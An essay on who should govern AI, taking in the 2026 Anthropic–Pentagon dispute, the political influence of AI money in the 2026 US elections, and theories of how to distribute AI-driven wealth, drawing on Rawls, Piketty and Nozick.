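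By this argument, coercion is a concern mainly when the market is concentrated. If people can choose among ten good AI assistants, there is little need for a public vote on whether one of them should buy meat, but if there is only one assistant, its developer would in effect be making law by deciding this.

Markets give users only a limited say in a company's rules. A company that writes bad rules may lose customers, and that is probably enough for matters like a chatbot's tone of voice or the jokes it tells. But a customer who spends $1 million a month has 50,000 times as much influence as one who spends $20, and people who don't use the product have none. Customers also have to accept or reject a product as a whole, and sometimes all the available products work the same way. For example, switching from an iPhone to an Android phone in 2020 would not have changed how contact tracing worked.

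The word "democratising" adds to the confusion. *4 ways to think about democratizing AI* summarises four meanings distinguished by Elizabeth Seger, an AI governance researcher: widening access to AI, widening participation in its development, sharing its benefits and sharing its governance. A cheap chatbot widens access without giving its users any say in how AI is governed. Allen and colleagues accept that consumer demand can justify a technology with minimal risks, but not a highly dangerous one.

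### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 a company and an elected government disagreed over which of them should decide how the military could use AI. Anthropic's contracts prohibited using its model, Claude, for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, ordered in January that the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use". On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to agree, and Anthropic refused.

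President Trump then told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk. The government also banned defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

The government's main argument is that elected leaders, not companies, should decide how a country defends itself. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes Trump's promise never to let a "woke company" dictate how the military fights. It also quotes a Pentagon spokesman, Sean Parnell, who said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in autonomous weapons without human involvement. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds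 to Federal Court’s Ruling*, writes that a company is free to criticise the government and decline its business, but that a supplier of vital AI creates uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful military uses. He argues that an officer in the middle of an operation should not have to wonder how a company's lawyers would read a clause.

Anthropic answers that it was only declining to sell certain services. In Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026), Anthropic's lawyer argues that if Claude doesn't meet the government's needs, the government can choose not to buy it. Drug companies have similarly refused to supply American prisons with drugs for executions, and states have continued to execute people by other means.

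This is a good answer as long as the Pentagon can get what it needs elsewhere. If one developer had a model far better than any other, its refusal to sell would effectively veto national policy, and the government's complaint would be much stronger. But the government did far more than take its business elsewhere. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* recounts Anthropic's point that the Pentagon was requiring it to keep supplying Claude for up to six months while forbidding other contractors to use it.

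Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two laws, and the courts have disagreed. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on 26 March and again on 27 August, when she set aside one designation. She called the government's record of its reasons "slim". Mealey's *Anthropic Largely Prevails In Suit Over Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that she found the government had violated Anthropic's right to free speech by acting in response to its public comments about the safe use of Claude.

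The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, refused on 8 April to suspend the other designation because it thought the possible financial harm to one company mattered less than the danger of judges managing the military's supply of AI during a war. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one, holding that weighing the risks of new technology was Hegseth's responsibility. According to Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), the court attributed the designation to the contract terms Anthropic had refused, not to its speech.

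Frazier criticises the court for relying on a dictionary in key parts of its ruling, when Congress's own words suggest it had different threats in mind (*Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, 2026). Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in November. Morse expects the court to agree, because the full court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

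Neither side has a complete claim to authority. No voter chose Amodei, and an elected president has a much better claim to decide what the army does. But Congress has not voted on most military uses of AI, so "any lawful use" can include anything the government's own lawyers believe no law forbids. For example, federal agencies have bought data about Americans' movements from commercial brokers without a warrant, and people disagree about whether that counts as mass surveillance. The people most likely to be killed by an autonomous weapon are foreigners, who have no say over either the president or the company.

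Anthropic argues in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Anthropic has an obvious interest in saying so, but people who disagree with its views on weapons can share the worry. Suppose five developers supply the Pentagon, and each can refuse a use it considers wrong. If the government could punish any refusal severely enough, one person would in practice decide for all five. Power would move from private companies to a public official and become more concentrated. This is more worrying if, as nonplus estimates, heads of government account for most of the risk of extreme concentration.

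The official is still easier to remove than a company's founder, provided that elections, courts and Congress work. But these are the institutions that a leader with obedient AI could most easily weaken. Congress could take the decision away from both sides by passing a law, enforceable in court, that sets out which military uses of AI are allowed. Companies could still decline to take part, and the government could buy from someone else.

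### More meetings or better agencies

The public can have authority over AI without being consulted on every decision. Himmelreich (2022), in *Against "Democratizing AI"*, opposes calls to involve more people in more decisions about AI. He argues that wider participation is not needed to make AI legitimate, duplicates existing institutions and uses up resources in ways that cause injustice. An evening meeting, for example, is harder for a single parent to attend than for a retired lawyer. He also thinks participation can leave moral problems unnoticed and is the wrong remedy for the injustices that motivate it. A town that is prejudiced against a minority might vote for a prejudiced policing algorithm.

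Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025), in *Don’t Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, reply that many sceptical arguments of this sort seem plausible at first but rest on misconceptions. They describe eight, which they call traps.

Himmelreich seems right about participation, but he doesn't refute most of the case against private authority. He wants the officials who carry out collective decisions to do so more democratically, and doesn't want companies to decide instead. Lazar's complaint about contact tracing is consistent with this, since a health ministry that answers to parliament could have chosen the design without consulting focus groups. The charge of duplication is weaker for the rules a chatbot follows on politics or crime, because most countries have no public body responsible for approving them.

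### If AI governed better

A more radical objection is that nobody needs authority from the governed if the results are good enough. The philosopher Richard Arneson argues in *Democracy Is Not Intrinsically Just* (2004) that a vote is a small amount of power over other people, and that nobody has a right to such power unless giving it to them produces the best results. He thinks democracy usually does produce the best results, and that this is its only justification. Jason Brennan argues in *Against Democracy* (2016) that citizens can reasonably object to being governed by ignorant voters, just as a defendant can object to being convicted by jurors who ignored the evidence. He suggests experimenting with systems that give informed voters more weight. If AI systems came to make better decisions than even informed voters, both arguments would seem to favour handing power to the AI.

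Some defenders of democracy reply that crowds are wise. If 101 people vote independently on a yes-or-no question and each has a 60% chance of being right, Condorcet's jury theorem implies that the majority will be right about 98% of the time. If each has only a 40% chance, the majority will be right about 2% of the time. Steingrüber and Baum also note that real voters influence one another, and that the theorem applies to experts too. Eleven experts who are each right 80% of the time do about as well as 101 voters who are each right 60% of the time.

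An AI system might forecast inflation better than any committee, and anyone could check its record. But suppose it took over a health service and lengthened average lives by a year, partly by moving money from the care of severely disabled people to the prevention of heart disease. Whether that was the right decision depends on how much one person's extra year counts against another person's care. Whoever sets the AI's goals has to answer that question, and a record of accurate forecasts doesn't qualify anyone to answer it for everybody else.

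Democracies already separate choosing goals from deciding how to meet them in some areas. The British government sets the Bank of England's inflation target, a committee of experts chooses the interest rate, and Parliament can change the arrangement. An AI system could replace the committee while the government kept setting the target. Lazar and Pascal fear that if AI carried out tasks much better than officials could, people would be tempted to let it choose the tasks too, and eventually set society's priorities. They might keep the formal power to overrule it but rarely use it, since research on automation has repeatedly found that people are bad at supervising machines that usually work.

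An instrumentalist could accept all this and still say that the gains might be worth it. If an AI government would save millions of children whom elected governments let die, it would be hard to tell their parents that collective self-determination mattered more. Lazar could agree, because his objection is only presumptive. But the parents would need good evidence that the AI government would save their children, and some way to take the power back if it didn't.

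## How concentrated wealth becomes political influence

A parliament can keep its legal authority over AI companies and still mostly do what their owners want. This can happen without anyone rigging an election if the owners have much more influence than other citizens over who gets elected, what legislators hear and what a government thinks it can risk doing.

### Equal votes and unequal influence

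In *Justice as Fairness: A Restatement* (2001), the American philosopher John Rawls argued that a just society must give citizens equal political liberties, such as the rights to vote, campaign and stand for office, and must also guarantee the "fair value" of those liberties. They have their fair value when people with similar ability and motivation have roughly equal chances of influencing policy and winning office, whatever their class or income. Rawls objected to wealth giving some people more influence than others, though he could accept that someone who spends every weekend canvassing has more influence than a neighbour who ignores politics.

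Rawls applied this guarantee only to the political liberties. A rich congregation can build a grander church than a poor one, but that doesn't stop the poor one from praying. Politics is more competitive, because an election has one winner, a minister can attend only so many meetings, and voters have limited patience for political messages. When one side pays for more messages, the other side becomes harder to hear.

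If two people each give 0.1% of their wealth to a campaign, the one with $100,000 gives $100 and the one with $25 billion gives $25 million, which is 250,000 times as much. The richer donor probably misses the money less. Rawls treated political influence separately from the distribution of income and wealth, so by his standards AI could make the poorest people richer and still leave them with too little political influence.

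The philosopher Ingrid Robeyns defends limitarianism, the view that nobody should have more than a certain amount of wealth. Her democratic argument for this view, in *Having Too Much* (2017), is that people who already have everything they need for a good life can spend the rest on politics without giving up anything important, and other citizens cannot match them. In *Limitarianism* (2024), she suggests a limit of around 10 million dollars, pounds or euros per person. Timcke adds in *AI, Inequality, and Democratic Backsliding* (2025) that rich people who can systematically outbid everyone else undermine democracy whether or not they intend to.

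### How money reaches policy

Campaign advertising is the most visible thing that political money buys, but it often achieves little. In a 2018 article, Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments on campaign contact, such as canvassing and leaflets. Their best estimate was that contact had, on average, no effect on which candidate Americans chose in a general election. Most voters already know which party they prefer. Persuasion works better in primaries, where all the candidates belong to the same party.

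Donating to campaigns can help people get meetings with members of Congress and their senior staff. In an experiment that Kalla and Broockman published in 2016, a political group asked 191 congressional offices to meet local supporters who had donated to campaigns, but told only a random selection of the offices that these people were donors. Members of Congress and their senior staff were three to four times as likely to make themselves available when they knew about the donations. Because the selection was random, this knowledge must have caused the difference, although the experiment didn't test whether the meetings changed any votes. Companies can also pay lobbyists to seek such meetings all year round.

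Owners of newspapers, television channels and social networks can influence what voters hear between campaigns. Some American towns got Fox News on cable before others did. Stefano DellaVigna and Ethan Kaplan found that between 1996 and 2000, the Republican share of the presidential vote rose by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more in towns that had the channel than in towns that didn't. A shift of that size can matter a great deal in a close election. In 2000, George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes out of almost six million.

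Governments also need experts to tell them which rules would work. The AI Now Institute argues that technology companies have shaped AI research in their own interests, partly because their laboratories are prominent at the main conferences. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson reported in *Science* in 2023 that about 70% of new AI PhDs in North America went into industry in 2020, compared with 21% in 2004. Many of these researchers no doubt give honest advice, but a legislator who wants an independent opinion on a company's claims has fewer people to ask.

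A company can also influence a government without spending anything on politics. In *Politics and Markets* (1977), the political scientist Charles Lindblom pointed out that governments need businesses to invest but cannot order them to. Politicians who fear unemployment will therefore make concessions before anyone threatens them. Texas, for instance, exempts data centres from its sales tax, at a projected cost of nearly $3.3 billion according to research cited in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026). States offer such terms partly because a company can build in a neighbouring state instead. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (Veitch, 2025) reports a similar warning from Paul Nemitz, an adviser to the European Commission, that large companies move easily across borders while the agencies that enforce the law are small and confined to their own territory.

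### Do the rich get their way?

Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page tried to measure the combined result in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014). They collected 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 about proposed changes to US policy and checked whether the government made each change within four years. For each question, they estimated support among people at the middle and at the 90th percentile of the income distribution. They also recorded which major interest groups supported or opposed the change.

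"Testing Theories of American Politics" (Gilens and Page, 2014) found that support from middle-income Americans seemed to affect whether the US government adopted a policy change when that support was analyzed alone. Its estimated effect was close to zero after accounting for the preferences of affluent Americans and interest groups. The government adopted about 18% of the changes that only a fifth of affluent Americans supported, and about 45% of those that four-fifths of them supported.

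Other political scientists objected that the two income groups seldom want different things. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien went through the same questions in *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017) and found that majorities of both groups were on the same side in about 90% of cases. In the remaining 185, the affluent got their way 53% of the time and the middle 47%, a margin too small to suggest an oligarchy. But counting majorities ignores differences in the level of support. A policy backed by 51% of the middle and 90% of the affluent counts as a case of agreement.

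The study also cannot show that money caused the pattern, because most members of Congress are affluent themselves and may simply share the opinions of other affluent people. It provides little evidence about billionaires, since it measures affluence at the 90th percentile, where a household earned about $146,000 in 2012. And pollsters rarely ask about proposals that never get onto the agenda, so the data don't capture a lobbyist's success in preventing a bill from being written. The study is good evidence that middle-class opinion does not control policy by itself, but weak evidence about who does.

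In *Income Inequality and the Erosion of Democracy in the Twenty-First Century* (PNAS, 2025), Eli Rau and Susan Stokes used statistical models to compare democracies around the world and study democratic erosion, in which elected leaders weaken the courts, the press or the electoral system that could remove them. Income inequality was one of the strongest predictors of erosion, and even rich and long-established democracies were vulnerable if they were very unequal.

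This is also a correlation. A corrupt government may increase inequality before it attacks the courts, or a country's history may explain both. Inequality changes slowly, so it is hard to isolate its effect within one country. Stokes argues that inequality makes citizens resentful and polarised, and so readier to tolerate a leader who attacks institutions. If she is right, extreme AI fortunes could endanger democracy even if their owners stayed out of politics.

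### AI money in the 2026 elections

Super PACs funded by the AI industry spent $79 million on races for 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). These committees can raise and spend unlimited sums on American campaigns, as long as they don't give money to candidates or coordinate with them.

Most of the money came through two opposed networks. Leading the Future wants light regulation and national rules that would override state laws. Its largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million.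 Anthropic gave millions to an associated non-profit on the condition that none of it be spent on elections.

The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had co-written the state's AI safety law and was running in a Democratic primary for Congress. Stan puts the spending at more than $8.1 million against him and about $15 million for him. Sledge, using federal election records, gives a slightly lower total of $21.3 million. Although his side spent more, Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. In October, Sam Altman said that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working. In November, groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. Her opponent, who had called her "Data Center Darline," won.

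These results support the objection that money often fails to win elections, but they are weaker evidence that it fails to buy influence. Leading the Future spent most of its general election money on safe seats, whose candidates hardly needed help, so it was probably seeking their goodwill. A large fund can also deter people. Sledge describes the model as amassing money to punish candidates who favour unwelcome regulation, as a cryptocurrency super PAC had done in 2024. A legislator who saw what happened to Bores might decide not to write a bill on AI, and election results would not show this. According to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), Bores thinks the spending drew attention to AI, so the deterrent may have partly backfired.

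Voters could not always tell who was paying. Bot Mutiny also reports that Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, and a watchdog alleges that this broke the disclosure rules.

Much more money went to the president than to congressional races. The technology executives who lunched with Donald Trump on 29 September, their families and their companies had given him $227 million, according to a tally by the campaign group Public Citizen cited in *AI Has Become a Punching Bag* (Dayen, 2026). The total includes donations to his campaign, his super PAC and his inauguration, legal settlements, and projects such as the White House ballroom. Elon Musk accounted for $105 million and Mark Zuckerberg for $23 million. After the lunch, the companies signed the White House Accord, a set of voluntary safety commitments that Zuckerberg had largely devised.

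The tally doesn't prove that anyone bought the accord. Musk has many interests besides AI, and an administration that dislikes regulation might have chosen voluntary rules anyway. But few other citizens had any chance to propose the terms, which is the kind of inequality that worried Rawls.

### Do rival companies check one another?

One could reply that rich people with opposed interests cancel one another out. The Bores race partly supports this, because Public First's money let Bores's supporters answer the attacks. If only Leading the Future had been well funded, voters would have heard much less from them.

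But rival networks check each other only on issues where they disagree. Both rely heavily on people or companies that profit from frontier AI, and a voter who wanted nobody to build AGI had no comparable donor on their side. The companies can also share an interest in avoiding 50 different sets of state rules, even if they disagree about what national rules should require.

Ordinary voters have beaten the industry without a rich ally. On 3 November, voters supported restrictions or bans in 40 of the 41 ballot measures on data centres, as Trapnell reports in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (2026). Ohio had 21 of the measures. Four towns there banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts, and several others banned all data centres.

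Local voters have real power, which is a good reason not to treat rule by AI companies as settled. That power works best against things people can see and hear from their houses. A town can refuse a data centre, but the company can look for another town, and the vote doesn't affect who owns the models or what the models do. Few people will ever vote directly on how a court should decide whether a model is too dangerous to release. Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders support the public debate over data centres but worry that it obscures the companies' wider political and financial influence (*AI Data Centers and the Concentration of Wealth*).

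### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential AI safety bill that Anthropic had written and had been showing to members of Congress. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the draft would let the government block a model only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent and came from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The expected harm would also have to exceed either $1 billion in damage or 50 people killed or seriously injured.

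Under a draft bill, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to suspend an AI model, and no other agency or official could suspend one. *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the court could then stop the model for 45 days. Outside evaluators would check the companies' models and report any imminent risk within 72 hours. The companies could pay the evaluators, provided the fee didn't depend on the result.

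Critics compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bill that a Republican and a Democrat had introduced in July. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, objects that evaluators under Anthropic's draft would need no licence, so they could compete to offer the least demanding audit. The draft would require a court to consider how blocking a model would harm its developer, its users and the public, but Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode noticed that it did not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

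Both bills would override some state laws on frontier AI, so Anthropic didn't invent that idea. But its version would also stop state courts and legislatures from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Hashim credits Anthropic with better provisions than the FRONTIER Act's on security, models that escape containment, and AI systems that automate AI research.

After losing Fable 5 for 19 days, Anthropic had good reason to want a court involved, and a hearing would have protected the model's users as well as the company. But a legislator with no stake could have kept the hearing and told the court to weigh the harm on both sides. When a regulated company writes the first draft of a law, it can combine a safeguard everyone needs with an advantage for itself, and busy legislators may not separate the two.

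Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, replied that policymakers had wanted to see how the company's published proposals might look as a bill. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes him as saying that Anthropic showed the draft to a few congressional offices and that the draft left out some of what the company wants to become law. Cimino also said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

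Public criticism changed the draft within days, before any legislator had voted on it, which was possible because somebody leaked the text. Companies in many industries offer draft laws to legislators, who can learn a lot from them. This is not corrupt, but such drafts would be easier to judge if the companies published them.

### The railways and the Gilded Age

In *AI’s railroad to corruption*, Zuckerman compares AI with the American railways of the late nineteenth century. He starts from *Financing the AI Buildout*, in which the Columbia University economist Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) estimates that the United States will invest about $10.3 trillion in AI data centres between 2025 and 2032. That would average 3.63% of GDP a year, compared with 2.24% for the railways between 1870 and 1890.

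The railways cut the journey from the east coast to California from months to under four days and let western farmers sell their crops in eastern cities, but they also made a few industrialists extremely rich. These men formed alliances called trusts, which let them charge monopoly prices, and often bribed politicians to leave the trusts alone. A railway owner could also make one town's land valuable and another's worthless by choosing where to lay the track. Zuckerman expects AI companies to gain a less visible kind of influence as more people use AI to find information.

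A large investment doesn't by itself corrupt anyone, and the $10.3 trillion includes projects that companies may yet cancel. Many farmers could also reach only one railway, while most users of AI can still choose among several companies. But the way companies are paying for data centres could add to their political influence. Van Nieuwerburgh expects the capital spending of five large technology companies to exceed $800 billion in 2026, more than their operations bring in, so they increasingly rely on leases, private lenders and joint ventures. The more lenders and funds have money in data centres, the more of them will complain if a government makes data centres less profitable.

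The history also supports an objection to the whole argument. Democracies have never fully controlled private economic power, yet American democracy survived the railway barons. Congress began to regulate the railways in 1887, and reformers later introduced the secret ballot and ballot initiatives. More than a century later, towns in Ohio used ballot measures against data centres.

Regulation did not immediately end the railways' influence. In 1892 Richard Olney, a railway lawyer who became attorney general the next year, advised a railway president not to seek to abolish the new Interstate Commerce Commission. He thought it satisfied the public's demand for supervision while supervising very little, and that it would come to take the industry's side. The reforms that followed took decades, and farmers and workers could press for them partly because the owners and the government still needed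 their labour and taxes. No country has fully achieved the fair value of the political liberties, but moving further away from it would still do harm.

### Limiting the spending or the wealth

If the harm is political influence, a country could perhaps limit political spending and leave the fortunes alone. Rawls recommended public funding of elections and limits on contributions. Britain has long capped party spending on general election campaigns, and the cap is about £34 million for a party that contests every seat in Great Britain. Limiting spending would be harder in the United States, where the Supreme Court ruled in *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976) that limits on campaign spending violate free speech, a decision Rawls thought was badly wrong.

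Such limits would be worth having. They would have stopped Andreessen and Horowitz from giving $25 million each, without the need to confiscate anyone's wealth. But they would apply mainly to campaigns, where AI money seems to have had the least effect in 2026. They would not have stopped Anthropic from drafting a bill or Texas from offering a tax exemption to companies that could build elsewhere. Robeyns also doubts that campaign rules would be enough, because rich people also influence politicians through friendships and social networks. Rawls wanted to spread the ownership of capital widely, partly to prevent a small group from controlling the economy and, through it, politics.

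A cap on personal wealth would disperse ownership, but not necessarily decision-making power. Under a $10 million cap, no individual could give $25 million to a super PAC. But a million shareholders who each stayed under the cap could together own a company as large as Google, and its executives could still lobby, hire most of the experts and decide where to invest. The cap would also be hard for one country to enforce against people who can move their money abroad, and it might discourage some people from starting companies, though probably fewer than founders claim.

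Much of AI companies' influence comes from providing things that legislators need and cannot currently get elsewhere, but governments could supply some of these themselves. The US Congress got independent technical advice from its Office of Technology Assessment until it stopped funding the office in 1995. Legislators with such advisers would have less need to ask AI companies how the industry should be regulated.

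## Who gets the gains: fair shares of wealth produced by AI

Even a well-advised legislature free of donor influence would have to decide who should get the gains from AI. If AI systems and robots take over work that people do now, the income from that work will go to the machines' owners unless a government redirects it. Many people own little apart from their ability to work.

Economists divide a country's income into labour income, meaning pay and benefits, and capital income, meaning the profits, interest and rent that people receive from owning things. The two shares add up to 100%, so if labour's share falls, capital's share rises.

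### Hammers and hands

In *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), the French economist Thomas Piketty argued that inequality tends to grow because the rich save more than other people and earn higher returns. Philip Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past but is probably right about the future. Their essay *Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025) explains that until now, accumulating capital has also made labour more valuable. A worker with two hands has little use for a third hammer, so as the number of hammers grows, each one earns less and employers will pay more for workers.

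Suppose owners have 100 machines that each earn $10 a year. They buy another 100, but there are too few workers to run them all, and earnings fall to $4 a machine. The owners' income drops from $1,000 to $800. Now suppose the machines can run, repair and build one another. Doubling their number might reduce earnings only to $8 a machine, and the owners' income would rise to $1,600. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that the American economy has behaved like the first case. They expect advanced AI and robotics to produce the second, with capital's share of income rising from its historical range of 20 to 40% towards 100%.

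This would greatly increase inequality, because wealth is distributed much less equally than income. The usual measure of inequality is the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same and 1 if one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income, 0.75 for wealth and probably above 0.9 for publicly traded shares. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth, and the poorer half hold about half of their wealth in property, mostly their homes, which would be no use in automated production. Trammell and Patel suggest that the Gini coefficient for income could settle at around 0.95. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

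Inequality might not stabilize even at that level, since people who saved more would keep pulling ahead. Founders of new companies have regularly become richer than people with old fortunes, but this would stop if AI systems founded the companies instead. Ordinary savers also cannot easily invest in private companies, whose share of American corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%.

### Would labour's share really fall to nothing?

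Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, finds it plausible that capital's share will rise, but he thinks a share of 100% would need much stronger assumptions. Either there must be no task left in which people have any advantage, or capital must keep growing forever. For capital to keep growing, each new machine must earn enough to cover its loss of value and give people a reason to save instead of spend. The rapid progress that lets machines replace workers also makes older machines obsolete. If AI hardware loses 30% of its value each year as a result, and savers want a 3% return, every new machine has to earn 33% of its price a year, however many machines there already are.

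People may also want other people to do some things for them. Alex Imas, an economist at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, told Patel in a June 2026 interview about an experiment in which people bid real money for an art print. They valued a unique print much more if a person had made it than if an AI had. When they learned there were 500 copies, they offered much less for the human's print but no less for the AI's, apparently because a unique print had felt like a connection to the artist.

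Trammell shows in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026) that even a mild preference of this kind could in theory keep labour's share high. He supposes that each person's satisfaction is 10(1 − e^−K) + (1 − e^−L), where K and L are the amounts of machine-made goods and human services that person has. Machine-made goods can provide up to ten units of satisfaction, and human services up to one. If everyone has one unit of each, human services get about 9% of all spending. But if machine-made goods increase tenfold while human services stay the same, an extra machine-made good is worth almost nothing, so human services get about 99%.

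Trammell doubts this will happen, because inventors keep creating new things to want. A Mongolian in 1400 might have predicted that once people had enough horses, yurts and yogurt, they would spend the rest of their income on singers. Concerts also take time, which people may prefer to spend on machine-made entertainment that is far better in other ways. Marginal Revolution's *The wisdom of Garett Jones* (2026) presents the opposite extreme as a thought experiment, in which capital becomes so abundant that it is free, like air, and its owners earn nothing from it.

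People's wages can rise even as their share of total income falls. Trammell points out that Italians earn more than they would if they were the only people in the world, even though everyone else together earns far more than they do. The same could be true of humans among robots, although he thinks wages could also fall to zero.

Nobody knows where labour's share will end up, but the moral question arises even if that share never reaches zero. Albrecht accepts that capital's share could reach 70 or 80%, which would already be a huge change.

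### The record low in 2026

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) puts labour's share of American business output, excluding farms, at 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. On a broader measure, employees' pay and benefits made up 49.6% of all income in the economy. According to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026), 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half. Both figures are well below the 60% that Kulveit and colleagues described as stable for over a century, partly because economists measure the share in different ways.

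AI cannot have caused most of the decline. Labour's share of business income was 66.2% at the end of 1960 and has mostly been between 54 and 57% since 2010 (Phillips, *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, 2026). Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve says the fall began in 2001 (EconoTimes, *US labor share of national income falls to record low*, 2026). Economists disagree about how much of the fall is due to automation, workers' weaker bargaining power and changes in how businesses record their income (International Business Times, *American Workers Are Getting The Smallest Share Of Economic Output*, 2026). Imas mentions research suggesting that with consistent accounting there has been no fall.

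AI may also be starting to affect workers by changing where money is invested. Krugman (2026), in *AI, Rising Inequality and Rising Oligarchy*, argues that spending on data centres is crowding out investment in housing and factories, which would have employed many more people. He expects wages to grow more slowly as a result but doesn't expect mass unemployment. American workers' real hourly pay rose by 1.0% in the year to the third quarter, while their output per hour rose by 2.1%.

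### A smaller share of a larger total

Suppose the poorest half of a population earns 20% of all labour income and 2% of all capital income. If labour income is 60% of total income and capital income is 40%, the poorest half gets 12.8% of the total (20% of 60, plus 2% of 40). If AI then reduces labour income to 20% of the total, the poorest half's share falls to 5.6%. If total income stayed the same, they would lose more than half of their income. But if AI also tripled total income, from 100 to 300, their income would rise from 12.8 to 16.8.

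| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| All labour income | 60 | 60 |
| All capital income | 40 | 240 |
| Poorest half: labour income | 12 | 12 |
| Poorest half: capital income | 0.8 | 4.8 |
| Poorest half: total | 12.8 | 16.8 |
| Richest half: total | 87.2 | 283.2 |

The poorest half is now 31% richer than before, but the whole gain comes from the little capital they own, so someone with no savings has gained nothing. The result also depends on how fast the economy grows. Total income has to rise about 2.3-fold before the poorest half is back where it started, which would take 28 years at 3% growth a year.

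People in the poorest half could make three complaints about this. The first is that they have too little, if some of them still cannot pay for food, housing or medicine. The second is that they have far less than others. The average person in the richer half now has almost 17 times as much as the average person in the poorer half, up from 6.8 times. The third is that they have no say over their share, which would be a reasonable complaint even if they still received 12.8%, if somebody else could reduce it at will.

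### Rawls and the 9% tax

Rawls's difference principle, from *A Theory of Justice* (1971), permits economic inequality only if it benefits the worst-off as much as possible. The poorest half's 31% gain is not enough to satisfy the principle, because another arrangement might help them more.

Suppose the government takes about 9% of the richer half's capital income and gives it to the poorest half. The poorest half would then have 38.4, three times what they had before AI. Even if the tax discouraged so much investment that total income only doubled, they would have 25.6, still well above the 16.8 they would have without the tax. Other things being equal, the tax would have to prevent more than four-fifths of the growth to leave the poorest half worse off than they would be without it.

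Albrecht would object that workers end up paying much of a tax on capital. If savers earn less, they save less, so companies have fewer machines and wages fall. He thinks this would be worst in the economy that Trammell and Patel describe, where investors can easily move or withdraw their capital. This is a serious objection to taxing capital heavily while most people still live on wages. It weakens once wages are a small part of income, but that is also when rich people will have the most to spend on opposing the tax. Trammell and Patel agree that the tax would slow growth, but they still favour it, particularly on large inheritances, because people seem to care less about what they leave to their heirs than about what they can spend themselves.

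The difference principle addresses the complaint about having too little and part of the complaint about having far less. It would allow a gap of 17 to 1 if that gap gave the worst-off the most they could get. It doesn't address the complaint about having no say, which Rawls dealt with mainly through his principle of equal political liberties.

### Nozick and the waterhole

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the American philosopher Robert Nozick rejected the idea that a society's wealth is a single total to be divided fairly. He held that people are entitled to whatever they acquired justly or received from someone who was entitled to give it. In his example, a million basketball fans each choose to pay Wilt Chamberlain 25 cents to watch him play. Chamberlain ends up with $250,000, far more than anyone else, but no one has been wronged. By the same reasoning, someone who pays $20 a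 month for a chatbot has no complaint when its owner becomes a billionaire.

Nozick also compared taxes on earnings from labour to forced labour. That comparison applies better to Chamberlain, who has to play the games, than to an heir who earns money from his AI systems without working. Nozick would still have defended the heir's property, though.

His theory limits what people can own. Nobody may take a resource out of common use if that leaves others worse off, so the owner of the only waterhole in a desert cannot charge what he likes. A scientist who invents a drug may refuse to sell it, because others are no worse off than if she had never invented it. An AI company is like the scientist if people can still live as they did before, but more like the waterhole's owner if AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy, as Kulveit and colleagues fear.

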